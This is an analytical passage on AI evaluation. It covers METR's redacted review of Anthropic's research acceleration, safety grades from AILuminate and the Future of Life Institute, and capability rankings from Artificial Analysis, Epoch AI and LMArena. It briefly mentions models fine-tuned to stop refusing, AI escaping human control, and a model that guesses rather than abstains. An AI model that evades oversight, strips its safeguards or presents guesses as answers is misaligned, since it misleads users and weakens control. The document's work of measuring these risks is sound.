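METR's figures also show that Anthropic could cross the threshold on one reading and miss it on another with the same data. Cotra's summary compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while Benzinga describes Anthropic as asking whether research is twice as fast as it would be *without AI*. If progress is at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic would then be moving twice as fast as before, but only 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast as it would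 without AI.

### Relying on METR's judgement

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR published a table showing that it could discuss AECI, the polls and some of what staff had said, but not key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

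The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI estimate and dispute its assumptions, but they cannot do the same for the 80% share because Anthropic redacted at least part of METR's case for it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports as a central finding that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming claim in the assessment, and it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

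The public evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores have probably been rising faster since October 2025, though the speedup could be small or nearly threefold. METR's claim that the pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI, draws on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

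There are good reasons to take that judgement seriously. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and, as usual, accepted free tokens but no payment. It had also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so Anthropic has little financial influence over it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

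METR needs access from companies, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect how much access it gets in future. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Another group of competent evaluators might have read the same files and settled on 1.5. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, which is a natural reading of the redaction summary, but outsiders can't tell how much stronger.

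In September, Cotra (2026) had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims an auditor could cleanly verify. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because other accountants know what the audit involved. Evaluators of AI research have no comparable procedure, so when a company removes the evidence, outsiders can't trust the method instead.

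A redaction summary also covers only what METR saw. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed this, but if it had described only the finished work, readers would not have known that the check had been planned.

### Anthropic's reasons and its newer terms

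Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might show competitors how to speed up their own research.

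The reason for the redactions is better than ordinary commercial secrecy. Anyone worried about AI research speeding up should not want one company's methods for doing so to spread to the others. But this reason applies most strongly to the evidence readers need, and more careful editing would not change that, because a precise account of why Anthropic's research is accelerating would also show other companies how to accelerate theirs.

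On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic had recently promised stronger outside assessment, including in an agreement with the White House. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions in its place. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

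Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

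These terms are considerably better for readers than those for the three autumn documents. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before the announcement, under a full veto. The two November documents came out three weeks after the announcement, yet METR states in both that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information. How much the narrower categories will help depends on how Anthropic interprets them. If it takes "model architectures" to include estimates of algorithmic progress, the next assessment could have many of the same gaps.

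Outsiders have suggested ways to test both METR's judgement and its access. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full assessment. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team with the same files could report whether it also reached a figure of about two, without publishing the evidence Anthropic wants to protect.

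## Safety grades: AILuminate and the AI Safety Index

Safety grades are meant for people choosing a chatbot, few of whom will read a 186-page Risk Report, let alone METR's reviews of it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, grades AI systems by how often they give harmful responses to hazardous prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades the companies that develop the systems, so a company's C+ from the institute is not a grade for its model.

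### From prompts to a grade

MLCommons was best known for measuring the speed of AI systems when it set up a safety group in late 2023. In April 2024 the group released a trial version of its benchmark, which Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. The trial version covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and three kinds of user (typical, malicious and vulnerable). The group defined 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven. It generated the tests' 43,090 prompts from templates, so they contained less independent information than the same number of separately written prompts would.

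Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use v0.5 to assess the safety of any system, and they anonymised the dozen or so models they tested. They also published all the prompts, so outsiders could inspect the test, but developers could train on it. The group expected to withhold some material from later versions.

Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 under the name AILuminate, and MLCommons' website still described that version in June 2026. According to the abstract of *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, the hazards include child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, defamation, privacy, hate, and bad advice on specialised subjects such as health. There are 12 in all. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* and MLCommons' own pages describe how a system gets its grade:

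1. The tester sends the prompts to the system, which can be a bare model or a product with filters, and records the responses.
2. An automatic judge decides whether each response violates a written standard. MLCommons built the judge by combining several open safety-evaluation models and fine-tuning them.
3. The tester calculates the percentage of violating responses for each hazard and overall.
4. The tester compares each percentage with that of a reference system and assigns one of five grades.

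MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference system as a composite of the two models that did best on the benchmark among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Models of that size are small by current standards. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that the reference system violates the standard 2% of the time.

| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
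|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 6% |

In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons said the aim was a grade that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models, but a nonexpert will probably take the word in its ordinary sense. Only "Excellent" has a fixed boundary. The other boundaries depend on the reference models, so if those models improved until they violated the standard 1% of the time, an unchanged system with a rate of 1.8% would fall from Good to Fair.

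AIwire reports that MLCommons acknowledges the grades are relative and that responses vary from one run to the next. The benchmark covers only single exchanges in English text, so it can't detect harm that develops over several exchanges. It also leaves out hazards that need a longer context to show up, such as bias. Because the grade counts only violating responses, a system that refused every request would get "Excellent".

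Supporting an "Excellent" grade also takes a lot of evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent responses with no failures to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. For a grade on a single hazard, all 3,000 responses must come from prompts about that hazard.

### One bad hazard out of twelve

MLCommons grades systems overall and on each hazard by the percentage of responses that are violating. The overall grade is therefore an average across hazards, weighted by the number of prompts for each.

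Suppose a system gets 1,000 prompts on each of the 12 hazards, and the reference rate is again 2% on every one. The system does well on 11 hazards and badly on suicide and self-harm:

| | Violating responses | Multiple of the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 11 hazards | 0.5% | 0.25 | Very Good |
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 6 | Poor |
| Average of all 12 | 1.5% | 0.73 | Good |

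The overall grade of "Good" doesn't describe the system's performance on any of the 12 hazards. If the overall grade were set by the worst category, it would be "Poor". Because the grade is based on an average, the system could give harmful responses to 30% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm and still get "Good" overall, with the other 11 rates unchanged.

Some violations are probably much worse than others, and users probably meet some hazards much more often than others, so an average is hard to justify. A defamatory sentence and useful instructions for a weapon each count as one violating response. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers also has good reason to care more about self-harm than copyright.

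However, simply taking the lowest grade across the 12 hazards would mark down many sound systems by chance. A system exactly as safe as the reference on every hazard deserves "Good" throughout. With 200 prompts per hazard, it would still have about a 75% chance of getting "Fair" or worse on at least one hazard. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, the chance is about 14%. These figures treat the reference rate as known exactly and the prompts as independent.

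The evaluator could fix this by keeping the average but lowering the overall grade whenever a hazard is clearly worse than the boundary, after allowing for sampling error. In the example, a rate of 12% over 1,000 responses has a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%. This is far above the 6% boundary for "Poor", so sampling error can't plausibly explain the result. Publishing the 12 hazard grades beside the overall grade also helps, provided that anyone quoting the result includes both.

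### Five judges, one set of answers

All of this assumes that the judge is right about which responses are harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They separated five popular safety benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, into their prompts and their scorers (the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold). They then used every scorer to grade 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, three had been altered to stop them refusing, and six were popular fine-tuned versions.

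Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers. The results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far apart the scorers were:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
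| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

Someone could accurately report that these models gave unsafe answers 12% or 97% of the time. Across the whole study, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more than the prompts for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

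The scorers disagreed most on the HarmEval prompts, which HarmEval's developers had selected with a toxicity filter. They disagreed less on prompts that ask for something specific, presumably because it is easier to tell whether a model has supplied it. Many of the disputed answers were borderline, such as a refusal followed by an explanation of the subject.

The models' ranking was stable except in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places depending on the combination. Buyers usually have to choose between models in the middle, since few would consider one altered to stop refusing.

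The study did not include AILuminate, which has some protection against harsh judges because it compares each system with a reference system. If a judge doubles every system's rate of unsafe responses, the ratio between a system and the reference stays the same. But the protection fails when a judge marks nearly everything as unsafe. If the reference system's rate were 97%, no system could exceed 1.03 times that rate, so even a system with every response marked unsafe would be graded "Good".

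False alarms also distort the ratio. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. A hazard's true rate of 0.5% would then be measured as about 2.5%, and a reference rate of 2% as about 4%. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, lowering the grade from "Very Good" to "Good". The same judge would make "Excellent" almost impossible to reach.

### Harm scores that don't agree

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether benchmarks agree about specific harms. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, they should rank models similarly on privacy, and their privacy rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the same benchmark's rankings for other harms. Otherwise the result depends more on the benchmark than on the harm. The figures below are average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

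| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. Even for fraud, the best of them, a benchmark's ranking of models was almost as closely related to its rankings for other harms. This may be because the fraud score mostly measures a general willingness to comply with bad requests. That willingness would be especially noticeable in a sample that includes models altered to stop refusing.

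For privacy and hate, the benchmarks seem to measure different things under the same name. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that an overall harm score can hide this, because benchmarks may agree in total while disagreeing about a category. They treat the analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by label. But AILuminate's hazards include both privacy and hate, so until someone shows that the benchmarks measure the same thing, readers should take "Very Good on privacy" to mean "Very Good by AILuminate's definition of a privacy violation".

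They recommend that evaluators publish the full scoring configuration, including the judge's version and instructions, and show whether the result holds under a reasonable alternative configuration. They also want evaluators to recheck judges as models change, since a judge that was accurate on blunt refusals may misgrade long, hedged answers.

### Grade-point averages for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year. For the summer edition, published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire.

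Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B+ is 3.3 and an F is zero. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Average | Overall grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
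|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The institute appears to round down to the nearest letter, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and the report shows it dropping a grade since winter. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising one grade from C to C+ would add 0.3/(5 × 6), or 0.01, to a company's average. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at C+, and one would have brought Alibaba Cloud level with Z.ai. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap of about 1.3 points between Anthropic and Meta is much harder to dismiss.

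Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain, and the domains then count equally. That gives a typical indicator in the safety frameworks domain, which has four, about 4% of the total, against less than 2% for one of the ten in information sharing. The second group includes whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company may have defensible reasons for declining either. (Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking.)

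The index has the same problem with averages as the chatbot example. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is every company's weakest domain or tied for weakest. Anthropic got a D+ in it. With an F, its average would have fallen by less than 0.3 and its overall grade would still have been C+. Anyone who thinks loss of control is the main danger will find that hard to accept. But if the institute graded companies by their worst domain, six of the nine would get an F, and readers could no longer see that Meta does considerably more than Mistral.

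### Practices, paperwork and models

The AI Safety Index mostly measures what companies do and disclose. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results for models. These four are in the current harms domain, which also covers watermarking, user privacy, military work and incident handling. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- and Meta got a D-, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. Even the grade for this domain is a poor guide to a particular model, because it depends partly on the company's military contracts, which have no bearing on how its chatbot answers a question about medicines.

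The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that doesn't test at all. A company may also get too high a grade if it publishes an impressive policy and ignores it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of importance and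 combined them into four dimensions that count equally: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does only 18% of what it should. They also assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company gets credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

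The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks, but its reviewers did the grading and gave Anthropic a B-. Anthropic had revised its policy between the two assessments, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The revision can't explain most of the difference, though, since its critics thought it weakened some commitments. To a newspaper reader, a B- sounds respectable and SaferAI's 34% sounds like a failure, but that impression depends on where each grader set the top of the scale.

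Averages hide differences here as well. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but NVIDIA got 14% for risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards, while xAI got 5% and made up the difference by describing risks in more detail. Grading by the lowest dimension score would also put OpenAI (28%) ahead of Anthropic (21%).

### A ceiling of 51% or 54%

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. The figure is useful because no company can object that a commitment is impossible when a competitor has already made it. The ceiling is 51% in one version of the paper and 54% in the abstract of the latest version.

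The difference comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling rose from 28% to 39%. With the other three dimensions at 47%, 54% and 75%, the two totals are:

(47 + 28 + 54 + 75)/4 = 51

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75)/4 = 53.75, or about 54

The figure could rise from 28% to 39% without any company improving. The earlier 28% equals OpenAI's score for risk analysis, the highest of any single company, so it seems to be the best company's total. As defined, the figure should instead combine the best scores on each separate criterion. The detailed scores support 39%, because the two parts of risk analysis have ceilings of 23% and 48% and weights of 35% and 65%, which give a weighted average of 39%.

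The correction is incomplete. The latest version still has 51% in its conclusion, and its appendix has 52%. The appendix uses 30% for risk analysis, which is again one company's total, this time Meta's in a slightly different set of scores. Using 30% gives a result of 51.5%.

The error doesn't affect the companies' own scores, and the ceiling is about three times the median whether or not the error is corrected. But finding it required the component scores. Stelling and colleagues published a score, quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so outsiders can redo the calculations. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute could check its averages this way.

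### Whether grades improve behaviour

Supporters of company grades argue that grading puts pressure on the lowest-rated companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A grade can also give staff who want better practices something to show their managers. Results for each criterion are more useful for this than the overall grade, which is also why STREAM's chart lists criteria separately.

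The record so far is mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the summer index, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't return the questionnaire. The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approach danger, even though the institute was grading them. These changes don't show what the companies would have done without grades.

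Grading did at least reveal some cases where companies weakened their frameworks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of "substantially accelerating" it. The next version dropped that figure, and Stelling and colleagues lowered the score.

As with STREAM, companies can improve a grade by writing more. Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues accept that some companies might make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

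The law may discourage this, but it could also discourage useful detail. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A company that replaces "we may pause" with "we will pause" gets a better grade, but it also takes on a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by staying vague.

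## Capability rankings and composite indices

Like a safety grade, a capability ranking of AI models has to combine different measurements, and combining them another way can put a different model first. Three well-known rankings use quite different methods. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, averages a model's scores on nine tests. The research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model to results from dozens of benchmarks. Arena, formerly LMArena, has members of the public vote between two models' answers.

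### A weighted average of nine tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index multiplies a model's score *s* on each test by a weight *w* and adds the results:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₉*s*₉

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the components of version 5.0.1:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% |
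| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command-line terminal) | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard physics problems) | 40 | 10% |
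| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 1,000 | 10% |

A component's effect on the index depends on how its score is scaled as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which rises when judges prefer a model's work to its rivals'. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 5 percentage points, which adds 0.75 points to the index at a weight of 15%. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much, but the table above would not change.

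FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests make up half of the index but contain only 308 tasks. By the formula given earlier, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 4 to 8 percentage points on each test. Multiplying each error by its test's weight, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.5 index points, or a 95% interval of roughly 3 points either way, from these four tests alone. This is an upper estimate, because FrontierCode gives partial credit and the testers repeat every task three or five times. The difference between two models is also more certain than either score, since both attempt the same tasks. Even so, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The top three models scored 58, 57 and 55 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October.

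Effort settings, which control how much computing a model uses on an answer, can change scores by far more than those gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at maximum effort but scored 35 at low effort, one point below Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum. Low effort cost about a tenth as much as maximum effort.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Evaluators rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so a plain average can't compare models over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

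expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

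For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes at once. Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark indicate how far apart the two are in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that have few tests in common. Benchmarks with steep slopes and consistent results automatically influence the estimate more, so nobody sets the weights by hand. But Epoch AI still picks the benchmarks, and if most of them tested coding and mathematics, ECI would mainly measure those skills.

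Each ECI score has a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the AI model's capability if the statistical model is right. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to them.

The intervals are calculated on the assumption that one number can describe capability. They also don't ensure that a ten-point gap represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

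### Ratings from votes

On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the names count. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns ratings *R* so that the chance of model A beating model B is

1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes an example using votes from July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and OpenAI's o3 came fourth with 1,079. By the formula, that 45-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to o3's about 56% of the time.

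Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each rank, showing the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole 95% interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In the July example, o3 ranked fourth, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lay entirely above o3's, but eight of the other nine models in the table had intervals reaching past 1,073, so o3's rank could have been anywhere from second to ninth.

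The spread covers only luck in the votes, and not the possibility that voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's practices favoured a few large companies. Developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena had also retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Training on the site's data could improve a model's results by up to 112%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

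Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the 112% came from a different test, Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. It also objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a rating, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in.

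A rough calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 points. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If a developer tests 50 identical versions, the highest rating should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the average by chance alone. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. A gain of 11 points still matters on a crowded leaderboard, and in the July 2025 example it would have lifted the eighth-placed model to fourth.

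The software developer Simon Willison thought that LMArena's first replies did not address the most interesting criticism, which was selective publication. A company that can withdraw weak versions without publishing their scores has an incentive to keep submitting new ones, and the public doesn't learn how often its models score poorly.

The site has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a rating from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. These changes deal with inflated ratings and unannounced retirements, but developers can still publish results selectively because Arena shares the results of unreleased versions only with them. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies.

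### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose that model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a science test, while model B scores 65 and 70.

| Method | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 67.5 | A |
| 40% coding, 60% science | 66 | 68 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 67.1 | 67.5 | B |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores, and it favours models without a weak spot. With an ordinary weighted average, A ranks first whenever coding gets more than 44.4% of the weight. Someone who wants a programming assistant has good reason to give coding more weight than that, while a laboratory may have good reason to give it less. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* allows for such differences by using different weights for different professions. Its index for finance and accounting, for instance, gives 30% to office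 tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

The choice of tests can change a ranking just as easily. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved up the Intelligence Index in September 2026 while the model itself stayed the same:

| Index version | Change to the tests | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | Eighth of 202 entries, with 61 points |
| 4.2 (4 September) | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond | Second, behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
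| 4.3 | Added AutomationBench-AA and a new version of Terminal-Bench | Tied with Fable 5.1 for first, with 53 points |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, where different settings of one model may fill several of the 202 places, so the comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. On 3 September the company said the two models performed similarly. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra four points ahead, and by 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at six points.

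Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it, and added private tests to make the index harder for developers to game. The newer versions may well be better, but three journalists could have accurately quoted three different ranks for Astra in the same week, so reports should give the index version with any rank.

### Second place with a 59% guessing rate

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. At that setting, Astra guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly, and declined to answer or answered only partly on the rest. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured a guess rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked sixth on the index with 50 points at high effort.

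AA-Omniscience is part of the index, so Astra lost points for guessing, but not many. The share of correct answers counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the guessing rate counts for 5%. Cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% without losing any correct answers would therefore add 0.55 × 5, or 2.75 points. A model that never abstained would lose at most five points for guessing.

Those few points can matter a lot to a user. If two models each knew the answers to half of all questions, the one with a guessing rate of 59% would answer about 30% of all questions wrongly, and the one with a rate of 4% would answer 2% wrongly. Astra partly makes up for its higher guessing rate by answering more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Astra, but a pharmacist looking up doses might prefer a model that guesses less often.

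A model's index score can also rise while a skill the index doesn't measure gets worse. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with Astra, scored two points higher on the index than its predecessor. On a separate test of answering questions about code, it scored 14 points lower because it left out key facts more often.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer formula would settle these disputes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands, and the proof carries over to AI rankings if tests are the voters and models the candidates. The demands are:

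1. The rule works for any set of rankings that the tests might produce.
2. If every test places A above B, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on where a third model comes.
4. No single test decides the result regardless of the others.

With at least two tests and at least three models, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one test ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three tests put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so there is no overall winner.

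Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that uses only the order of the candidates. It does not apply to a weighted average, which also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. However, a weighted average treats a point on one test as worth a fixed number of points on another. In the Intelligence Index, that number depends partly on the decision to divide Elo ratings by 2,000.

The geometric mean doesn't require tests to share a common unit, because doubling every model's score on one test leaves the ranking unchanged. It still requires a choice of weights and a meaningful zero on each test, and a model that scores zero on any test gets zero overall.

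The third requirement matters in practice for LMArena. If voters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the ratings of two AI models, A and B, depend partly on their results against a third, C. Retiring C can then change the order of A and B, even without new votes comparing them.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible disagreement between tests. If one model is ahead on all the tests, any sensible rule will rank it first, so how much the theorem limits rankings in practice depends largely on how often tests disagree.

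### Where one scale works and where it fails

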